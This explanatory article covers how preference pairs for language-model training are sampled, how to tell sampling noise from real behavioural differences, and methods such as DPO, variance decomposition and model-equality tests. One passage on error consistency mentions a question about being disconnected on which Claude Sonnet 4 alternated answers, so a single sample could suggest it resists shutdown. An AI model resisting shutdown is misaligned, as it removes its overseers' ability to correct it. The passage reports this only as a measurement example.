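# Sampling Noise and Genuine Behavioral Differences in Preference Data

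## What is a preference pair, and where do its two responses come from?

Preference data is made up of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the response judged better as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually after a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The label may come from a person or from another language model. Training on many pairs makes responses like the chosen ones more likely and responses like the rejected ones less likely.

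In many datasets, one model wrote both responses by answering the same prompt twice. The difference between them may then come from random sampling rather than from how the model usually behaves. In other datasets, two different models wrote the responses, and the difference may reflect a consistent gap in ability or style.

### How a model samples a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

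p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives their probabilities. Its last column, calculated from the others as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, shows how often two independent draws would differ at this step.

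| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

To pick a token, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose share of that interval contains it. It then appends the token to the text and computes new scores for the next one. An early difference therefore affects all the text that follows, because once one reply has opened with an order lookup and the other with a question, the model is continuing two different texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens, so two long responses drawn at an ordinary temperature seldom match word for word. Sampling noise is the variation that comes from these random draws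 alone, while the model stays the same.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token instead of drawing one at random, repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this variation to rounding. Computers get very slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order depends on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that outputs differed on exact repeats at temperature zero roughly a quarter of the time for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and under a tenth of the time for Meta's llama3.1-8b.

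People who build preference data worry about getting two identical responses, which leave nothing to compare. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that below a certain temperature, which differs by model, repeated responses are largely identical and cannot form pairs.

### From two responses to an updated policy

Suppose a customer writes, "My parcel arrived broken. Can I have a refund?" This message is the prompt, x, and the model samples two responses to it. Response A apologizes, asks for the order number and explains how long a refund takes. Response B only asks for the order number. A labeler prefers A, so A is the chosen response, y_w (w for winner), and B is the rejected response, y_l. The model being trained is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

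What happens next rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e^r, with r an ordinary score that can take any value, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

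The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and labelers should prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%. A difference of 0.1 gives 52.5%, which makes the pair a near-tie. Repeated judgments would split almost evenly, so a single label is close to random.

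The Bradley-Terry model was not made for this use. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that it assumes each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. They also point out how few comparisons each response gets. On a public chatbot leaderboard, 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a preference dataset is usually compared only once. That is too little data to estimate its score directly, so a neural network has to predict the score from the text, using what it has learned from other responses.

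That network is the reward model. Its training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L_RM = −log sigmoid(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

Here r_φ(x, y) is the score the reward model gives response y to prompt x, and φ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. With scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.31. If the labeler had picked B, the loss on the same scores would be 1.31, and training would raise B's score and lower A's. The formula doesn't include the labeler's reason for choosing A or how strongly they preferred it.

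Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The best policy under that penalized objective has a known form, and by rearranging it they could write the reward in terms of the policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between responses to one prompt, that awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, again averaged over pairs:

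L_DPO = −log sigmoid(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives to the whole response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. At the first step the policy and reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the bracket equals 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss has fallen to 0.626.

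Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight when the policy's implied rewards contradict the label. At the first step the weight is exactly one half for every pair, whether the two responses are nearly tied or one is plainly wrong.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the final policy that DPO reaches if it fully minimizes the loss and the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. This policy is proportional to the reference policy times (π_w / π_l)^(1/β), where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If both responses came from the same model and a coin toss decided which was labeled chosen, π_w and π_l would be identical, the ratio would be 1 everywhere, and the final policy would equal the reference policy. That holds for unlimited data,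 but in a finite set of pairs, chance differences between the chosen and rejected responses need not cancel out.

### Four sources of pairs

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sort preference datasets by where the responses come from and how they are labeled, which yields four common arrangements.

| Where the responses come from | How the label comes about | Same model? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
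| Two samples from the policy | A judge compares them | Yes | Yes |
| Two samples from one other model | A judge compares them | Yes | No |
| One sample from each of two models | A judge compares them | No | Usually not |
| One sample from each of two models | The stronger model's response always wins | No | Usually not |

The judge may be a person, a language model or a reward model. The standard procedure, described by Rafailov and colleagues, is to sample responses from the policy. Developers often draw more than two. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), they commonly generate a small number per prompt and then label either one pair or all of them, though human labels are expensive compared with extra responses. Labels from a reward model are cheap. For their same-model datasets, Huang and Goyal drew five responses per prompt and used a reward model to select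 the pair with the widest reward margin.

The fixed rule avoids even that work, but it can disagree with a judgment of the individual responses. In one experiment, Huang and Goyal took a response from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for each prompt. A reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so a rule that always chooses Gemma's contradicts the reward model on about 30% of pairs. The rule reflects the average gap between the two models (the generator-level difference) and ignores the gap between the two responses in the pair (the sample-level difference).

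A preference pair is same-model if one model wrote both responses, and on-policy if both came from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Sampling twice from the policy gives a pair both properties, so they are easy to confuse, but a pair can have one without the other. *CroCo* (2026) used pairs generated by aya-3B to train aya-3B itself and also to train a different model, EuroLLM-9B. The pairs are same-model in both cases, but on-policy only in the first. A pair can also be on-policy but cross-model, if two recent versions of a policy supply one response each. An experiment that compares a policy's own samples with pairs from a mixed pool of other models changes both properties at once, so its result alone cannot show which of them mattered.

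Some cases don't fit this scheme well. The candidate pool in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice, at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. If a pair takes one response from each setting, both come from the same weights but are sampled from different probability distributions.

### How the well-known datasets sampled their responses

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI mostly compared responses from InstructGPT's own policies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of the responses came from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and some came from later versions trained with reinforcement learning.

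Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data contains response pairs from several sources. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a system and picked one of two responses at each turn; the two could come from the same model or from different ones. The base portion, 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, used a single model throughout. For another 54,000 comparisons, the system generated several candidates, most often 16, and used a preference model to select among them. The last 22,000 came from policies that Anthropic retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest mark, so the data excludes the near-ties that workers noticed.

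To make its pairs more varied, Meta had annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) compare responses sampled from two variants of the model at varying temperatures. The annotators graded their preference from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". Meta gathered over a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, it collected new comparisons using the latest versions of the model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it has seen.

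*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took its responses from a pool of 17 models rather than from the policy being trained. The models varied in size and family so that their responses would not be too alike. Four models, picked at random, answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Any developer can reuse such a dataset without sampling responses themselves. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses this design, with 30 models ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters.

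A more recent open recipe, the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025), combines the fixed rule with judged pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage uses 125,000 pairs labeled by rule, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. In the rule-labeled pairs, the chosen response always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the larger model averages 83.2 on ten benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1. In the multi-turn pairs, only the final turn differs.

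For the judged half, the Olmo team first tried the UltraFeedback method with newer models in the pool and a better judge, but this brought no gain over their older data. They suspect that most models in the pool had become so capable that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in quality. They then made sure that weaker models always contributed a response, and used the worst response in each set as the rejected one.

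## When is a difference between two responses only sampling noise, and how can one tell?

Of the two replies to the customer with the broken parcel, only response A apologized. A labeler who prefers A is comparing two texts, and that preference can be correct even if the same model wrote both. But if it did, two replies, one with an apology and one without, are too few to tell whether the model apologizes to customers nine times in ten or one time in ten.

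Two responses from the same model can therefore have a real difference in quality. If one gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong, a label that favors the right one is correct. (The label on a near-tie may flip, but that is noise in the labeling, not in the model.) Establishing how the model usually behaves, or how it differs from another model, requires repeated samples rather than a single pair.

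### A disposition is an average

Suppose the behavior of interest is hedging, meaning that a response qualifies its answer with phrases like "it depends". Let h(y) be 1 if response y hedges and 0 if it doesn't. The model's hedging rate on a prompt x is the average of h over all the responses it might give:

d(x) = E[h(Y) | x]

A model's disposition to hedge is the average of d(x) over a stated set of prompts at a stated temperature. The same definition works for any feature someone can score, such as length, correctness or politeness.

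How often a model gives an answer is more informative than whether it ever gave it. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked each of 44 models four times to pick a word, and 27 of them answered "serendipity" at least once. A model that gives this answer only 20% of the time would still have a 59% chance of giving it at least once in four tries.

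Responses vary for two reasons: prompts differ, and repeated samples on one prompt differ. The law of total variance separates them:

Var(h) = Var[d(x)] + E[Var(h | x)]

The total variance in scores is the variance between prompts plus the average variance between samples on the same prompt. The second part is the sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this split to tests of language models, writing each score as the question's average score plus a random part with mean zero.

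The overall rate doesn't determine the split. Here are three ways for a model to hedge in 60% of its responses:

| Hedging rate by prompt | Variance between prompts | Variance on one prompt | Two samples on one prompt differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every prompt | 0 | 0.24 | 48% of the time |
| 30% on factual prompts, 90% on medical ones, half of each | 0.09 | 0.15 | 30% of the time |
| Always on 60% of prompts, never on the rest | 0.24 | 0 | Never |

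In the last row, hedging has no sampling noise, though the wording of the responses may still vary. A preference dataset built only from that model's responses would have no pair in which one response hedges and the other doesn't.

How much of a difference is sampling noise also depends on the feature being compared. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models answer 10 versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. Variation among repeated answers from one model to one prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but 34% of the variance in how many ideas there were. Comparing two single answers would therefore be more informative about originality than about the number of ideas.

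### Why two samples from one model have no expected difference

Let Y1 and Y2 be two independent samples from one model on one prompt. Swapping them changes nothing: the model is exactly as likely to produce the text of Y1 first and Y2 second as the other way round. Statisticians call such a pair exchangeable. It follows that for any feature f,

E[f(Y1) − f(Y2)] = 0

Before anyone labels the pair, neither position has longer, more accurate or more hedged responses on average. Now let p(Y1, Y2) be the probability that the labeler prefers the first response. The expected gap between the chosen response Y_w and the rejected response Y_l is

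E[f(Y_w) − f(Y_l)] = E[(2p(Y1, Y2) − 1) × (f(Y1) − f(Y2))]

A systematic gap appears only if the labeler's choice depends on what the responses contain. If the labeler tosses a coin, p is one half and the gap is zero. If the labeler always picks the first response, p is 1, but the gap is still zero because first responses are no different on average from second ones.

Suppose a model hedges 60% of the time on every prompt, and when only one response in a pair hedges, the labeler picks it 75% of the time. The chosen responses will then hedge 72% of the time and the rejected ones 48%. That 24-point gap is real, and training on it should make the model hedge more. But the gap comes entirely from the labeler's preference, since the model had the same 60% chance of hedging in each response.

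If hedged answers tend to be longer and the labeler likes long answers, a hedging gap will appear even if the labeler doesn't care about hedging itself. A selection rule can also create a consistent difference. In Huang and Goyal's same-model datasets, the five draws per prompt were exchangeable, so any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses came from the reward model that picked the pair.

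When the paired responses come from different models, a difference between chosen and rejected responses can also come from the models' own habits. Say model A hedges in 60% of its responses and model B in 70%. If a fixed rule always chooses B's response, the chosen responses hedge 10 percentage points more often than the rejected ones, even though the rule ignores hedging. A judge who reads the responses can produce a smaller difference in the same way. Suppose the judge cares only about accuracy and picks B's response 80% of the time because B is more accurate, regardless of whether it hedges. The chosen responses then hedge 68% of the time and the rejected ones 62%. Training on these pairs would reward hedging, although the judge was indifferent to it.

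The argument about same-model pairs holds only if both samples come from the same weights, prompt and temperature, and the model does not see the first response when it writes the second. Asking for "another, different answer" in the same conversation violates these conditions, as does drawing the first response at temperature 0.7 and the second at 1.0. Meta's practice of pairing responses from two variants of Llama 2 also violates them, even if the variants are closely related.

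It is also a statement about averages, so small datasets will show gaps by chance. With coin-toss labels and the 60% model, the hedging gap across 1,000 same-model pairs has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one dataset in twenty would show a gap of more than 4.3 points in either direction. A gap of 24 points is far outside that range, but a developer who found a gap of 3 points could not yet say that labelers like or dislike hedging, because a gap that small is within the range expected from chance.

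### How little one pair shows about two models

Now suppose someone wants to know whether B really hedges more than A, and has one response from each. To keep the arithmetic simple, let A hedge 60% of the time on every prompt and B 70%. There are four possible outcomes:

| | B hedges | B does not hedge |
|---|---|---|
| **A hedges** | 42% | 18% |
| **A does not hedge** | 28% | 12% |

The two responses differ in hedging in 46% of the pairs. B hedges in 28 of these and A in 18, so a reader who concluded from one such pair that the hedging model was the more cautious would be wrong 39% of the time.

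More samples help, but slowly. With 20 responses from each model, A still hedges at least as often as B in about 31% of experiments. With 100 from each, this falls to about 8%, but a conventional significance test would detect the gap only about a third of the time. Detecting it in four out of five experiments (80% power) at the 5% significance level takes about 356 independent responses from each model.

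A single pair falls far short of that number, but a whole dataset can far exceed it. UltraFeedback averages roughly 15,000 responses per model, enough to estimate a model's hedging rate to within a percentage point. A dataset may therefore contain very good evidence about the average difference between two models even though almost no single pair in it reveals much about that difference.

Researchers could also show labelers several samples from each source at once, as Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) did with groups of robot trajectories in *Promptable Behaviors*.

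### More prompts or more samples per prompt

Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons when both models answer the same prompts. The number of prompts needed is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, K is the number of samples each model gives per prompt, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average variances on one prompt, and ω² measures how much the gap itself varies from prompt to prompt. The first bracket depends on the significance level and power, and its square is 7.85 for 5% and 80%. If A hedges 60% of the time on every prompt and B 70%, ω² is zero and one sample per prompt gives n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353. (The figure of 356 comes from a slightly more careful formula for comparing two percentages.)

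The advantage of using the same prompts appears when rates differ between prompts. Return to the version of model A that hedges on 30% of responses to factual prompts and 90% of responses to medical ones. Suppose first that B hedges at 40% and 100%, so that it is 10 points ahead on both kinds. Then suppose instead that B hedges at 60% and 80%, which is 30 points more than A on factual prompts and 10 points less on medical ones. B's overall rate is 70% either way. The formula gives these numbers of prompts per model:

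| Design | B ahead by 10 points on both kinds | B ahead by 30 points on one, behind by 10 on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, one sample each | 353 | 353 |
| Same prompts, one sample each | 212 | 306 |
| Same prompts, ten samples each | 21 | 59 |

Pairing removes the noise that arises when one model happens to get more of the medical prompts. Repeated sampling then averages away the sampling noise but does not reduce ω². In the right-hand column, at least 31 prompts are needed no matter how many samples are drawn per prompt, because the average gap depends on the mix of factual and medical prompts.

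If each response costs money, repeated sampling is also more expensive than using more prompts. Ten samples on each of 59 prompts is 590 responses per model, nearly twice as many as one sample on each of 306 prompts. For a fixed number of responses, one per prompt is the most efficient way to estimate an average gap. But it mixes the two kinds of variance, so nobody could tell from such data whether A hedges at random or consistently on certain prompts.

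Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of sampling noise, because that changes what is being measured. Suppose a single token decides whether a response hedges. At temperature zero, two models that had hedged 60% and 70% of the time would both always hedge, so the gap between them would disappear. If the rates had been 45% and 55%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 100. Miller's own example is a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, though its knowledge hasn't changed.

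Another mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same prompt as independent observations. If ten samples on each of 59 prompts are counted as 590 independent observations, the error bar will usually be too narrow. Miller recommends averaging the samples for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. Treating related prompts as independent can also make the error bar too narrow. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

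### How large the sampling noise is in practice

Miller set out the method but gave little data on how much averaging helps. Wang (2025) provided that data in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using millions of answers to individual questions and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". Prediction noise was larger for most pairs of models.

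On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with around 1,000 answers per model to each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth of that from prediction noise when two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were compared on a programming test. This second case is closest to preference training, where the models being compared are often successive versions of one policy. Such versions do poorly on the same questions, so pairing their results by question removes most of the data noise and leaves the sampling noise.

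Wang illustrates the effect of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, a comparison that uses one answer per problem and no pairing can establish only a difference of 11 percentage points or more. Either pairing or averaging over many answers per problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

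Lowering the temperature shifts the noise from prediction to data. On a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. The lower temperature made the models more consistent on each question without making the comparison more reliable, which fits Miller's warning.

Taking only a few samples per prompt can also make a model look sensitive to the prompt when it isn't. If a model hedges 60% of the time on every prompt and someone takes five samples per prompt, some prompts will show a rate of 20% and others 100%. The apparent variance between prompts is 0.24/5, or 0.048, when the true value is zero. Wang subtracts an estimate of this excess. Without the correction, estimates of data noise from five answers per question were off by about 70% on MATH500, and adding more questions didn't fix the error.

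For data with one response per model per prompt, Wang shows that a simple test gives nearly the same result as the variance calculations. The test ignores ties and counts the prompts on which only B shows the behavior and those on which only A does. It then divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, and a result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the hedging example, 100 prompts would typically give 28 for B and 18 for A, and 10/√46 is 1.47, so the difference would not be significant.

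All of Wang's data comes from tests with right and wrong answers. The split between the two kinds of noise may be different for hedging, tone and length, and the results from Haase and colleagues suggest that it can differ even between two features of the same response.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The same distinction matters when a model does something wrong. It may make that mistake nearly every time, or it may have made it once by chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors accordingly:

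error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behavior is from the target, and variance measures how much individual samples scatter around that average. In most of machine learning, researchers estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and sampled it repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If the model's programs pass a given test in 60% of samples, the squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.24, so variance makes up 60% of the error.

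They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly more variance, but accuracy differed little. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

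Their most vivid example is a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample. They picked it because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical. Still, a pair of responses to that question from the same model would often contain both answers. Someone who read only one response might report that the model resists shutdown or that it doesn't, depending on which one they read.

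Two details limit how far these numbers apply to preference pairs. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 samples used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each, so the measured variance includes some effect of the prompt. Measuring bias also requires a correct value to compare against. Most matters of style, such as how often to hedge, have no correct value, so one can measure a disposition and its variance but not a bias.

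Thirty samples were enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark, but Hägele and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily hold for single questions. If a model hedges 60% of the time on one prompt, an estimate from 30 samples has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

They also took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but the bias did not change. Resampling is a good way to find out whether a mistake is consistent, because a consistent mistake remains however many answers are averaged.

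### Comparing a model with itself

Before interpreting a difference between two models, it helps to sample one model twice and compare the two batches as if they came from different models. This shows how large a difference sampling noise alone can produce. If the model hedges in 60% of its responses, two batches of 100 will differ by 10 percentage points or more about one time in six. A 10-point gap between models A and B, with 100 responses each, is therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently.

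The two batches have to be separate. If they share responses, the noise looks smaller than it is, and Wang includes a correction for this case. *Strangers to Themselves*, a 2026 study of how well models predict their own behavior, extends the idea by calculating a "noise ceiling" for each behavior. This is the best score a perfect predictor could get given the uncertainty in the measured rates, so a predictor that scores below 100% may have no room to improve.

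It is harder to decide what should vary between the two batches. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at temperature zero on 150 tasks that required calling software tools. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or back across the ten runs. They then made harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding an instruction to use the tools provided. Each model's average score moved by at most two points, but different tasks passed. One would hope for a stable average like this from a disposition, even when individual outcomes change.

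Their headline result, that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, is much too high. It divides the spread of outcomes on single tasks by the spread of averages over 150 tasks, and averages vary less. On a common scale, the ratio is roughly between 1 and 5. That still justifies including some rewording in the control if the claim is about how a model behaves in general rather than how it responds to one exact wording.

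### Testing whole distributions

All of this assumes that someone has already decided to count hedging, but two models may hedge at the same rate and differ in many other ways. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked more broadly whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. They had in mind customers who pay for access to a model over the internet and can't see whether the provider has altered it.

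Their test uses a quantity known as the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a measure of similarity k between two responses, and then compares similarity within each set to similarity across the sets:

MMD = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)]

A and A′ are separate samples from the first model, and B and B′ are from the second. As an example, k could be 1 if both responses hedge or neither does, and 0 otherwise. Two responses then match 52% of the time if both come from the 60% model, 58% if both come from the 70% model, and 54% if one comes from each. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.54, or 0.02. It would be zero, apart from noise, for two sets of responses from the same model.

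Gao and colleagues used a measure that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, so it isn't specific to hedging or any other behavior. To decide whether a result is large enough to matter, they compared the reference model with itself 1,000 times, drawing both sets of responses from it and checking how large the MMD came out by chance. If extra samples from the reference model are too expensive, one can shuffle the responses between the two sets instead.

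With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressing the model's weights or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It detected further training more than half of the time after only 42 training steps. It also detected every swap to a different model, except swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where its power was around 75%.

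In a test of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave responses that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. One service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Developers often collect responses for preference data through such services, so two responses labeled with the same model name may come from different distributions. The exchangeability argument would then fail without anyone noticing.

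*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less success with the method, with power below 20% for detecting compressed versions of smaller models. It also found that two copies of the same model could differ considerably when they ran on different software, even with a reputable provider. A positive result may therefore reflect the serving software rather than training. Running both models and the control on the same system would guard against this.

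Later tests need fewer samples from the suspect model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the suspect model and about 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the one response ranks where a random draw from the trusted copy would. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the lowest temperature and checks which tokens tie as the most likely. A token that appears from one model but never from the other suggests a change.

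None of these tests identifies which behavior differs or which model's responses are better, and a small change in punctuation habits could be enough to trigger them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find specific differences, such as one model hedging more. One language model is given about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and describes how the two sources seem to differ. Another is given that description and single responses to prompts not used in the first step, with their sources hidden, and scores how well each response fits the description. A proposed difference is accepted only if the scores separate the two sources after a statistical correction for the number of proposals tested.

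One test of the procedure compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt a persona with an unmodified copy. The procedure identified the persona in all four runs for each of 36 personas. Results were weaker when models had actually been retrained or edited. Across 135 topics, about 108 proposed differences held up for a Llama model retrained on reasoning transcripts, but only about 41 did for a model that had undergone knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model's weights. The other 94 or so had seemed plausible based on a language model's side-by-side reading of 20 pairs, but they failed on the next batch of prompts.

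## How much do responses from one model vary?

Two responses from one model usually differ in wording but may give the same advice, express the same values or reach the same answer. Labelers can only choose among the responses they are shown, so a preference dataset can only record preferences about the ways those responses differ.

### What people prefer and what models write

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) compares the range of responses people like with the range models produce. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One was the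 answer Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ordinarily gives. The researchers had the same model write the other three and selected them by hand, so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual autonomy). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, environmental protection, a say in decisions).

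In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people leaned toward each of the four combinations of values. Most of the variation was between individuals rather than between countries. These averages exclude choices of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Including those choices shifts the averages toward self-expression.

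Zhang and colleagues then had each of 21 models answer the same requests 20 times at temperature 1. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced response. Its verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time on the hand-labeled responses. In English, almost every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of the participants' scores fell. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

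For preference data, it is more useful to know how often a set of four responses contains at least one of a given kind. Averaged over models, four ordinary samples included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. If a model had the same chance of giving a traditional response on every prompt, 15% would correspond to about 4% per response. Even if that chance varies by prompt, at most about 8% of pairs of ordinary samples can have one traditional response and one that is not.

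The researchers then asked each model to write all four responses at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. With ordinary sampling at 4% per response, a set would need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

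One request was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four ordinary samples from GPT-4o all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four varied responses, one defended taking a break, one offered to talk through the task, one proposed five minutes of work first, and one praised slowing down.

Responses written together like this are weak evidence of how the model usually answers, because it can write a traditional answer on request even if it almost never gives one by default.

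### Why missing responses limit what training can teach

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the sampled replies are secular, the labels will contain no information about this preference, no matter how many labelers are hired.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. They compared three sets of candidate responses: ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, PRISM's original responses from 21 models (not the same 21 as in the survey comparison), and varied responses from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value.

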